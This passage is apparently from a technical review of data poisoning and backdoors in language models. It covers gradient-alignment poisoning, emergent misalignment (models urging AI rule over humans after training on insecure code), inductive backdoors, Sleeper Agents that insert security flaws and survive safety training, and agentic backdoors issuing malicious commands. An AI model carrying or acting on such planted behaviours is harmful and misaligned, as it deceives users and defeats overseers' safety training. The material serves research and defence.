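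Different examples can change a model's weights in the same way. Training on an example moves the weights in a direction given by its gradient. If the gradients of several harmless examples add up to the gradient of a target example that is not in the training data, a small training step on them has nearly the same effect as a step on the target. In two dimensions, for instance, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0), a direction that neither has alone. The attacker wants the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the sum of the poison's gradients to be as close to 1 as possible.

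*Winter Soldier* tested this by pretraining models of three sizes from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned. It measured the share of tokens in the secret response that were among the model's 20 most likely choices at each position. In a clean model, a random token would rank that high about 0.04% of the time, since the vocabulary has 49,136 tokens. In one comparison using five-token responses, the rate rose with model size from 20% to 80% to 100%. In the strongest result, a clean model had about a 10⁻⁵⁵ probability of doing as well by luck. Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

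This is very strong evidence that the models had learned something about the secret, but the measure is lenient. A token in twentieth place counts as a success, even though the model would rarely write it. The study was meant to let the owner of a dataset detect whether somebody had trained on it, and a weak effect is enough for that. An attacker who wanted to change what users see would need a stronger one. Putting the secret itself in the training data also worked much better than the indirect poison.

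The poison transferred to models that started from different random weights and had different sizes. Poison designed on the largest model was even the most effective against the smallest. It also worked to some extent on a model that divides text into tokens differently. This is hard to explain, because the calculation matches gradients at one set of weights, while a new model has different weights that change throughout training. Presumably models trained on similar text develop similar enough gradients for the match to hold, but *Winter Soldier* offers no theory of when it should.

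In this attack, the amount of poison mattered more than its share of the training data. With about the same amount of poison, the rate was 25% in training sets of 5 billion and 10 billion tokens, and 20% in one of 20 billion. That fits the explanation based on opposing data, since random prompts practically never occur in clean text. However, the attacker needs a model similar enough to the target to design the poison. The resulting text was also gibberish, and it is unknown whether fluent text could achieve the same match, or whether the method could plant a meaningful behaviour instead of a random string.

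### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In subliminal learning and gradient alignment, a reader cannot see what the data teaches. Sometimes the reader can see it, but the model learns a much broader behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some recommended harmful actions, for example, or argued that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

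The effect depends on what the examples imply about the writer. Training on the same insecure code did not make the model malicious when users in the training data asked for it for a computer security class. When the training data contained insecure code only after a trigger, the model was malicious only when the trigger was present. So a backdoor can produce much broader behaviour than the poisoned examples show. Nief and colleagues note that later work found emergent misalignment in several model families and sizes.

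Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. After they trained a model to use outdated names for birds, it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century and described the telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, and it adopted his persona even though no single fact identified him.

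They also planted what they call inductive backdoors, where neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data. One used the *Terminator* films, in which the same kind of robot is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. The researchers trained a model only on the protector's good intentions. When they told the model that it was the year of the first film, it took on the killer's aims. This connection must have come from what the model learned about the films in pretraining, so such a backdoor can only work if the model already knows the relevant facts.

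The leading explanation is that pretraining gives a model many kinds of character to imitate, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to imitate some of them. Somebody who secretly writes dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too, unlike somebody who writes it for a class. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, provides evidence for this. It identifies a feature of the model's internal state that is active when the model processes speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Syla and Li similarly suggest that training on insecure code moves the model in a general "malicious" direction, which then affects other kinds of output.

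*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why the model doesn't simply learn to write bad code. The researchers showed that a narrow solution exists by adding a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. But the general solution fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to small disturbances, so ordinary training is more likely to produce it.

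### Does one principle cover all of these effects?

Perhaps training favours whichever internal change accounts for the most data at the lowest cost. A simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose a model can fit each of n examples through a private change that helps only that example, or through a shared change that helps every example a little. A private change of a given size improves its example's score by 1, and a shared change of the same size improves every example's score by s. The gradient is then 1 along each private direction and ns along the shared one. After a small step with learning rate η, each example's score improves by

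η(1 + ns²)

The 1 comes from the private change and the ns² from the shared one, so the shared change contributes more once n is greater than 1/s². If s is 0.1, that happens above 100 examples, and with 6,000 examples the shared change accounts for 98% of the improvement. If s is 0.01, the two changes contribute equally at 10,000 examples, as in the table for log-linearity.

In emergent misalignment, the shared change would be a more malicious character, which the results of Soligo and colleagues directly support. In subliminal learning, the change would be the teacher's preference, which slightly improves the student's predictions for many different lists of numbers. In Phantom Transfer, the change would be an attitude that makes many small choices of wording more likely.

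*Winter Soldier* fits less well, because a secret response made of random tokens does not account for the poison in any useful sense. The attacker has arranged for the gradients to add up to a push towards that response. A weaker principle, that the model's behaviour changes in whatever direction the summed gradients push it, would cover this case too, but it is little more than a description of gradient descent, and no experiment on a model trained that way could refute it.

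The stronger principle could turn out to be wrong, and its simplest form already has. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, student models reached a similarly low loss either with or without learning the teacher's preference, depending on the optimiser. The data alone therefore does not determine which change a model learns. The principle needs a measure of how hard a change is to learn that accounts for the optimiser and for which weights training can alter, and nobody has yet shown how to calculate this for a realistic model. A second difficulty is that openly biased, steered answers failed to transmit an attitude, even though a favourable attitude to Catholicism would seem to be the best available explanation of text that praises Catholicism.

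A fair test must rank the possible changes before training. For one poisoned dataset, researchers could find a steering vector for each of several candidate traits and measure how much each vector, at a fixed length, improves the original model's predictions on the data. If students repeatedly acquired low-ranked traits but not high-ranked ones, the principle would be wrong. Blank and colleagues made similar measurements, but they compared how well a trait's vectors predicted data from different models, not how well rival traits predicted the same data. Emergent misalignment allows a sharper test. Researchers could construct training data that a narrow rule fits better than a malicious character does, and with a smaller change to the model. If the model still became broadly malicious, efficiency could not be the reason.

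## What the poison leaves in the model and whether later training removes it

A model stores what it learned from poisoned data only in its weights. Developers usually then train the model on clean data, which adjusts the same weights. How much of a planted behaviour survives should depend on how the weights store it, especially on whether it uses separate parts of the model or shares them with normal abilities.

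### A backdoor as one more feature of the data

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that there is no formal difference between a backdoor and a natural pattern in the data. It defines a feature as any rule that assigns 1 to inputs with some property and 0 to all others, so "contains cat ears" and "contains the trigger" are both features. In both cases, the model has learned to associate a property of the input with a certain answer.

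Their examples come from image classifiers. When they pasted hats onto photographs of cats without changing the labels, the trained model became more likely to predict "cat" for pictures of people wearing hats. They also found a backdoor that nobody planted in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that image models trained on clean data have natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor.

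Two training sets could be identical even though one came from a photographer who liked cats in hats and the other from an attacker. A detector that sees only the data must classify both the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. This argument assumes that the trigger can be anything and that the detector has no information about what clean data should look like. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to drop one of these premises by assuming something about the clean data or the attack.

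They propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on inputs with some feature when exactly k training examples have that feature. (The output is a score that is higher when the model gives the label in the training set, which for poisoned examples is the attacker's.) The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the model. Photographs of a rare dog breed are a strong feature, because each new one helps the model a lot, while grass is a weak one. For a backdoor that works, g is low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between. The assumption is that it rises more steeply than g does for any other feature with the same number of examples.

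Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the strength of a pattern in the data, meaning how much one more example of it changes the model's behavior, by training 100,000 small models, each on a random half of the data. In seven of eight settings, the estimates separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. In the eighth, half the poison was already enough for the full effect, so one more example changed nothing and the measured strength was about zero. The method worked there too when they trained each model on 30% of the data instead of 50%. In one typical setting, removing the most suspicious tenth of the examples raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 20% to 85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points.

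This method finds influential patterns whether or not they are malicious, so a person still has to judge whether the hats are an attack. It also requires training a huge number of models, which nobody could do with large language models. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples of the same task can determine whether a model learns the backdoor at all, so inspecting examples one at a time is not an adequate substitute.

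An attacker who controls the training can do much more than one who only poisons data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but has a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. Someone who only poisons data has to plant something that ordinary training will pick up, so there is more hope of finding it inside the model.

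### Comparing a clean and a poisoned model

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, fine-tuned clean and poisoned versions of the same language models and tested each with and without the trigger. In each of the four conditions they measured a margin, which is the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the original one. They then split the total change, from the clean model without the trigger to the poisoned model with it, into three effects:

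total = trigger effect + weight effect + interaction

The trigger effect is the change from adding the trigger to the clean model's input. The weight effect is the change from using the poisoned model on ordinary input. The interaction is whatever remains, and so appears only when the poisoned model sees the trigger. These are the results for a version of Google's Gemma-2 with 9 billion weights that sorts news articles by subject:

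| Type of trigger | Trigger effect | Weight effect | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 | 27.1 |
| Natural phrase | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| Sentence style | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 15.4 |

The interaction makes up at least 86.6% of the total in all three cases. This is largely expected, because a backdoor that works only with the trigger has to produce a large interaction. It would be more useful to know which parts of the model cause the interaction.

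Zeng and colleagues investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 131,000. A "feature" here is a direction in the model's internal state, which need not match any property of the input that a person would name. A feature's contribution to the margin is its activity multiplied by how much its direction favours the attacker's label. The researchers took the 60 features whose contributions changed most and sorted them by when they were active.

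They did this for two kinds of poison. Wrong-label poison takes a text from one class, adds the trigger and gives it the label of another class. Correct-label poison adds the trigger to texts that already belong to the attacker's class, so every label is true. The last two columns give the number of features of each type, averaged over the three triggers:

| Type of feature | When it is active | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
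|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Almost only in the poisoned model with the trigger | 30 | 13 |
| Suppressed | In every condition except that one | 14 | 11 |
| Mixed | Always, but typically more in that condition | 11 | 25 |
| Weight-modified | More in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger | 5 | 12 |

One interaction feature, for example, had an activity of 14.1 in the poisoned model when the trigger was present and at most 0.5 otherwise. Features like this dominate when the labels are wrong, but when they are correct, more of the backdoor lies in features the model also uses for ordinary inputs.

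The difference makes sense because the model has to learn different things from each kind of poison. If an article about football is labelled "business", only the trigger explains the label, so the model has to treat the trigger as separate evidence. If an article about business has that label and also contains the trigger, the features that recognise business news already explain the label, and the trigger only has to become associated with them. Zeng and colleagues use this difference to explain why the defences they tested mostly worked against one kind of poison and failed against the other.

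To test whether such features cause the behaviour, they then ran the poisoned model with a set of suspicious features clamped to their values in a reference model. Most of the attacks had succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the reference was a cleanly fine-tuned model, the attack success rate fell to 15.4% or less across three models, three datasets and six attacks, and usually below 6%. When the reference was only the original base model, the rate fell to 28.2% or less. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by a few points at most.

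This is good causal evidence that the backdoor acts through identifiable features. It is weaker evidence for the four types, because Zeng and colleagues chose which features to clamp by how far their activity departed from that on a small clean sample, rather than by type. For each model, they also reported the best result that preserved its accuracy. Most of the tasks had a fixed set of labels, so the division between wrong and correct labels may not carry over to open-ended text.

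### Shared machinery

A backdoor planted in pretraining seems to rely even more on the model's normal abilities. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors that switch the output from English to French or German. The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

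The researchers used activation patching to test one attention head at a time. They ran the model on English text followed by a fake trigger, replaced the head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated the test without any trigger to find the heads the model uses to identify the language of a text. The lists of the ten most important heads from each test had between three and six heads in common, whereas two random lists would rarely share even one.

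Switching off the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, so the causal evidence is better for German. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that French is a default for these models, which trained on a lot of it. They caution that harmful backdoors may work differently.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found a similar concentration with several other triggers. Making a single attention head in a critical layer attend equally to all tokens reduced the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%. The study also concludes that different backdoors in one model share pathways.

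A model has to recognise the trigger as well as produce the behaviour, and it might use new features for the first and old components for the second. That would reconcile the results above with the interaction features, which were almost inactive on ordinary inputs. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms in the first quarter of the model's layers, well before most of the processing that determines the output.

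If that is right, removing a backdoor while keeping an ability the model should still have, such as writing German, requires breaking the link between the trigger and the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Training on clean data offers few opportunities to break that link.

### Pretraining attacks that outlast the later stages

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether poison in pretraining data can survive later training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then put them through clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. An attack counted as persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

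| Behaviour | Trigger | Result with a 0.1% share | Result with lower shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Persisted | Persisted at 0.01% and 0.001% |
| Repeat the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Persisted | Not tested |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety | Not tested |
| Favour a product or a false fact in comparisons | No | Persisted | Not tested |

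The 0.001% figure therefore applies only to the gibberish attack, the simplest of the four. That share is a million tokens, a little over twice as many as the 250 documents contained in the main experiment by Souly and colleagues. At the highest share of poisoned data, some of the finished models wrote gibberish after the trigger on every test prompt.

Even a small effect can count as having "persisted" under this definition. The few percentage points of planted preference that Graf and colleagues still found after clean instruction tuning could qualify, if the difference was measurable.

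It is unclear why the attack on safety failed. Zhang and colleagues write that safety training overwrote the backdoor, but the trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making them write incoherent text. The researchers also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the intended pattern. They could not measure most of the attacks properly until the models had learned to chat, so they cannot say how much of each backdoor existed before clean training began.

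The same problem affects *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by researchers from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere. It gives the most striking example of a harmful backdoor surviving clean training, because the models were later fine-tuned on about 150,000 clean examples, many of them command-line tasks of the kind the backdoor affects. But the largest model's 92.7% success rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The rate for a single attempt is 50.9%.

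| Model size | File-path trigger, any of 32 attempts | File-path trigger, one attempt | Rare-string trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare-string trigger, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rate of at least one success in 32 attempts can be much higher than the single-attempt success rate. If every attempt succeeded with the same probability p, at least one of 32 would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)³². For p = 10.9%, that is 97.5%. The actual figure of 51.9% is much lower because the successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs. Counting a success in any of 32 attempts is reasonable for an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, which is how the researchers justify it. The single-attempt rate better reflects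 the risk to one user on one occasion and is more suitable for comparison with attack success rates in other studies.

For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt rate went from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The initial rise does not show that clean training strengthened the backdoor, because the first figure was measured before the model had learned the chat format and averages three runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. The last two stages are more informative, and they left this backdoor almost unchanged, though reinforcement learning slightly weakened the rare-string one, from 13.8% to 10.5%.

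The result depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. The largest model reached 92.7% when the documents presented the association between trigger and command as a fact, but only 3.2% when they acted it out in imitation conversations. The researchers suggest that clean chat training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct a false belief that can influence the model's actions.

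### How quickly clean training weakens a backdoor

Researchers can see a backdoor decay only if they measure it before clean training starts. Souly and colleagues could do this with their German backdoor in Pythia because it works without any chat format. They planted it with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, waited until the attack success rate was close to 100%, and then trained each model on at least 1,700 batches of clean text. The success rate fell slowly in every case, though faster in some than in others.

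The backdoor's success rate under one of the three mixtures fell faster than under another at first but was higher after about 3,000 steps, so a single number such as a half-life cannot describe how durable a backdoor is. Because they tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues decline to say which property of the poisoning caused the difference. Their result does show that backdoors with the same success rate at the end of poisoning can differ in durability, so the success rate does not fully capture how the weights store the behaviour.

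In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining, then completed the original schedule with about 1,000 clean ones. Each tenfold increase in the number of clean batches lowered the success rate by about the same amount. Clean training also quickly stopped the model from switching to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so for a while the backdoor became more precise.

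Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. Llama was trained on all its poisoned examples and refusals first. Training it next on 100,000 harmless requests with ordinary answers cut the attack success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples there were.

Souly and colleagues also tried training directly against the planted behaviour, using German questions answered in English. One hundred of these examples reduced the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. None of the examples contained the trigger, and they worked because they changed how the model handles German in general.

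In other studies, results varied widely with the attack. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning cut a plain backdoor's success rate to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, but a different type of backdoor survived almost completely. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. In one setting, five of six backdoors still worked more than 83% of the time after clean fine-tuning. In another, fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on its normal task fell from 83.56 to 8.66. The training seems to have destroyed much of the model's ability along with the backdoor.

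### Does the backdoor survive because clean data lacks the trigger?

A common explanation for why backdoors persist is that clean training data never contains the trigger, so training never corrects the model's response to it. This would be exactly true of a model that learned a separate prediction for every context, and clean training would never remove the backdoor from such a model.

The claim can also be put in terms of gradients, which makes it measurable. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, bounds the effect of one clean training step on a backdoor. To a first approximation,

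change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × |g_b| × |g_c| × cos θ

Here η is the learning rate, g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean data's loss, and θ is the angle between them. Clean training reinforces the backdoor if the gradients point in similar directions and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. If they are perpendicular, cos θ is zero and the clean step does not affect the backdoor. The usual explanation amounts to the claim that the gradients are always perpendicular.

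They need not be, since all contexts share weights. In the simple model used earlier for shared weights, the log-odds of the planted behaviour are a on ordinary inputs and a + b with the trigger. Clean data never changes b, but it keeps pushing a down. The push is proportional to the probability of the planted behaviour on ordinary inputs, which is about eᵃ when it is small, so it weakens as a falls. Solving this for a gives

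a = −ln(1/p₀ + t)

where p₀ is that probability at the start and t is the amount of clean training, measured as the number of examples times the learning rate. Suppose p₀ is 0.1%, b is 11.5 for the trigger, and a similar phrase has a b of 7:

| Clean training t | Ordinary inputs | Similar phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 52% | 99% |
| 9,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 91% |
| 99,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 50% |
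| 999,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 9% |

This reproduces two results from Pythia. The log-odds after the trigger fall with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, and the response to similar phrases disappears long before the response to the trigger itself. Clean data without the trigger removes a backdoor very slowly, so the usual explanation is partly right, but it wrongly suggests that such data has no effect.

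Even this improved version leaves much unexplained. It uses only one number, b, for how firmly the backdoor is planted, so two backdoors with the same success rate should decay along the same curve, but those in Pythia decayed along different ones.

It also fails for the backdoor in Llama that makes the model answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless requests with helpful answers removed this backdoor, even though such examples train the model to comply, as the backdoor does. This may be because long fine-tuning changes many weights at once and can accidentally break a delicate connection. The vision-language model that lost both its backdoor and its normal performance may be an extreme case of the same thing.

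Differences between attacks also complicate this explanation. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, clean data was equally unlikely to contain the trigger whether the planted behaviour was writing gibberish or answering harmful requests, but only the gibberish behaviour persisted. The explanation can be revised to account for this. Safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, so it covers everything about the poisoned examples except the trigger, whereas no stage of training specifically teaches a model not to write gibberish. Clean training seems to remove a backdoor fastest when it trains the model against the planted behaviour itself, which also fits the result with German questions.

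The same repair does not work for the agent. If a backdoor were protected by its trigger's absence from clean data, the rare string should have lasted at least as well as an ordinary kind of file path. It did far worse, at 10.5% against 92.7% for the file path. The comparison is imperfect, because the tests used different tasks and the rare-string backdoor may have been weaker from the start. But the two forms of poison also had very different success rates with the same trigger, and how often that trigger appears in clean data cannot explain this difference.

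### Removed or only suppressed

A backdoor can also outlast training meant to remove it. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. As Souly and colleagues summarise it, the researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, one of which inserted security flaws into code, and both survived standard safety training. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from small models.

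According to Zhang and colleagues, the main limitation of *Sleeper Agents* for data poisoning is that its backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which few outside attackers could arrange. The paper shows that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor once a model has it, but not that poison scattered through pretraining data would produce one as durable.

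Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. They found that this may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The table above suggests how that could happen. Training on inputs that resemble the trigger lowers the model's response to them, but its response to the real trigger can stay high.

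Training a model on something unrelated can remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in an agent based on Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned the agent to have a second backdoor with a different trigger. This erased the first backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the first backdoor survived fully or in part, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead. The first backdoor never survived intact when the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names.

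The researchers then trained the agent to behave normally when it saw the second trigger. The first backdoor's success rate was below 5% after 35 of 40 such runs, although none of this training contained the first trigger. This fits the finding that backdoors share pathways, so that disabling a pathway for one disables it for others. It is evidence against the idea that a backdoor survives any training that leaves out its trigger.

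The model may still recognise the original trigger afterwards. Huang and colleagues used a method that estimates which words an intermediate layer makes the model more likely to produce. In one agent that behaved normally again, words connected with the original backdoor still appeared among the top ten candidates in some layers. This is only one example, and the researchers calibrated the method on data that included poisoned examples, which could have made those words more prominent. But the result is consistent with the simple model of shared weights, in which clean training leaves b unchanged even when the attack almost never works.

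An attack success rate of zero therefore does not prove that the poison left no effect on the model. One test would be to train a cleaned model and a never-poisoned one on the same small number of poisoned examples. If the cleaned model learned the backdoor much sooner, the clean training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing what the model had learned about the trigger.

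## Whether the poison needed can be predicted in advance

Predicting an attack means using the behaviour, the data, the model and the training recipe to estimate how much poison it will need. The estimate has to be a probability because chance can determine whether a run succeeds, as it did in the agent runs by Pallakonda and colleagues that differed only in their random seed. They also found that the poison count determines whether the backdoor installs, but not how strong it is once installed. For an attack like this, the quantity to predict is therefore the probability that the backdoor installs.

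Some of the theory predicts how much poison an attack needs, but the predictions aren't useful for language models. Manoj and Blum's bound is far too high, and Seddik and Seddik's formula depends on the strength of the trigger, which nobody knows how to measure for text.

### Curves fitted to finished experiments

An early attempt at a formula comes from Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*. They poisoned preference data so that models would mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump, when a trigger appeared. They varied the poison share r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the results to

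ln f = sr + c

where f is the fraction of answers that mention the name, and s and c are fitted numbers. The last column of the table follows from s. R² is the proportion of the variation that the fitted line accounts for.

| Model | Name | s | c | R² | Extra poison share for ten times as many mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Tesla | 93.94 | −7.22 | 0.99 | 2.5 points |
| Phi-2 | Trump | 58.04 | −5.68 | 0.89 | 4.0 points |
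| Llama-3-8B | Tesla | 143.37 | −7.41 | 0.97 | 1.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Trump | 182.83 | −4.85 | 0.71 | 1.3 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | Tesla | 153.99 | −7.36 | 0.97 | 1.5 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | Trump | 182.42 | −5.82 | 0.98 | 1.3 points |

Anyone could measure c beforehand, because with no poison f is e^c, which is how often a clean model mentions the name. The slope s is harder to predict because it varies threefold, and not in a consistent way. Trump has the lower slope in Phi-2 and the higher one in the other two models.

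The formula also gives wrong values within the range it was fitted to. An exponential curve has no upper limit, but a model cannot mention a name in more than 100% of its answers. For Llama and Trump at a 3% share, the formula gives 189%, whereas the benchmark's main results show a rise of 86 percentage points. For Qwen and Tesla, it gives 6%, whereas the measured rise is 65 points. An R² of 0.97 on a logarithmic scale evidently does not rule out a tenfold error. These calculations assume that the logarithm is natural and that f is a fraction, which gives nearly the right value for Phi-2 and Tesla.

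Even a better curve would have applied to only one trigger. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on Llama with Tesla as the name, the success rate ranged from 5% to 97%.

The formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted have a more sensible shape, since they level off. Their formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/n)^(0.9^β), can be turned around to give the poison count β for a desired success rate:

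β = ln(ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR)) / ln(1/0.9)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000. The actual runs needed between 50 and 90. Rounding may explain much of the gap. The printed 0.9 could stand for anything from 0.85 to 0.95, and across that range the formula's answer for the smaller dataset goes from 20 to 65. The program that found the formula presumably used more digits, but predictions from the published version could be off by a factor of two even on the data it describes.

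The other two formulas have problems of their own. For Llama, the program found

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

which can never exceed 86%, although one of the Llama models, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. For Pythia it found 0.0047^(0.37^β), which reaches 80% when β is about 3. Three poisoned examples cannot be what that means, because even the most dilute poisoned batches in those runs held about a hundred. Presumably β counts batches there.

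Souly and colleagues checked the formulas by cross-validation, which means leaving out some results and predicting them from the others. This tests a curve only between and around the points it was fitted to, and neither study reports a test on a dataset a thousand times larger, another model or another behaviour. Souly and colleagues also warn that the program's result depends on which mathematical operations it is allowed to use. A convincing test would be to fit the curve on datasets of up to 100,000 examples, publish the prediction for ten million, and then train on that many.

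### What smooth training implies

Halder and colleagues started from the mathematics of training instead and asked how the damage from poison should grow with its share. Their basic result can be worked out for a model with one weight, t. Let the loss on clean data be t²/2, which is lowest at t = 0, and the loss on poisoned data (t − 1)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. Training on a mixture with poison share ε minimises

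(1 − ε)t²/2 + ε(t − 1)²/2

The slope of the training loss is (1 − ε)t + ε(t − 1), which simplifies to t − ε. Training ends where the slope is zero, at t = ε, and the clean loss there is ε²/2. Raising the poisoned share tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, therefore raises the clean loss a hundredfold, from 0.0000005 to 0.00005.

The same holds for any number of weights. To a first approximation, the poison moves the weights by −εH⁻¹g, and the loss on clean test data rises by

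(ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

Here g is the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and clean losses at the clean optimum. H and G measure how sharply the clean training loss and the test loss curve upwards around that point. The square appears because a loss is flat at its minimum, so a small change in the parameters raises it only slightly. If the losses are smooth (strictly, analytic), training reaches the minimum, and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction, then the damage can only grow as a whole-number power of the poisoned share, and in general that power is 2.

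Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers in real language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail for language models. During training, the exponent fell from about 1 towards zero in the smaller models and rose from about 1 in the larger ones. An exponent of 1.3 would mean that ten times the poison does 20 times the damage.

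### Heavy tails and fractional powers

Halder and colleagues propose heavy-tailed data as the explanation, meaning data in which extreme examples are rare but common enough to matter. They show how this works in a solvable model where the learner caps the influence of any one example at τ. Lowering the cap weakens the pull of each poisoned example but also discards more of what the learner could get from rare clean examples. The best cap therefore depends on how much poison there is, and this dependence produces fractional powers.

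Suppose the chance that an example's size exceeds u falls as u^(−q). With plenty of data for each weight, the damage is proportional to

(Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ)²

where A and B are constants. The two terms balance when τ is about ε^(−1/q), and the damage is then proportional to ε^(2 − 2/q). When data are scarce relative to the number of weights, the damage is instead

Kτ^(−q) + Cετ²

with K and C also constant, and the best cap gives ε^(q/(q + 2)). If q is 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5, so ten times the poison does ten times the damage with plenty of data and about three times with scarce data.

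The two cases differ because, when data is plentiful, every weight receives many clean examples, which dilute the poison. When data is scarce, a poisoned example may land on a weight that few or no clean examples affect, and move it a long way. A larger ε increases the number of weights affected, but not how far each one moves. The relevant share of rare triggers explains their success in a similar way, although Halder and colleagues were studying general degradation.

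In a real language model, they argue, limited training time acts as the cap. Training quickly finishes learning in directions where the loss curves sharply, but not in those where it is nearly flat. Suppose that after time T, the clean learning still left to do has shrunk to T^(−β) and the poison's influence has grown to εT^γ. The two are equal when T = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage is then proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

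In principle, this could give an exponent before any poisoned run, because β depends on how many nearly flat directions the clean model has. Halder and colleagues measured this in one model with 168 million weights and found a power law with an exponent α of about 0.3. With the neutral values they suggest for everything else, the damage exponent is 2 − 2/(2 + α), or about 1.13. But the measured model is close in size to the smallest one in their poisoning runs, and they say the formula does not apply to small models, which are in a different regime. They also have to assume that training lasted about as long as the balancing time, and they expect the law to change for very small shares. They present the argument as a plausible but not established mechanism for language models.

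All of this concerns how much worse the model becomes at predicting clean text, not whether an attack succeeds. A backdoor with a rare trigger hardly affects predictions on clean text. The poison in these experiments did pair a trigger with gibberish or French, and Halder and colleagues also tested the models on poisoned text, but they fitted their law only to the clean results.

### The attacker's side of the calculation

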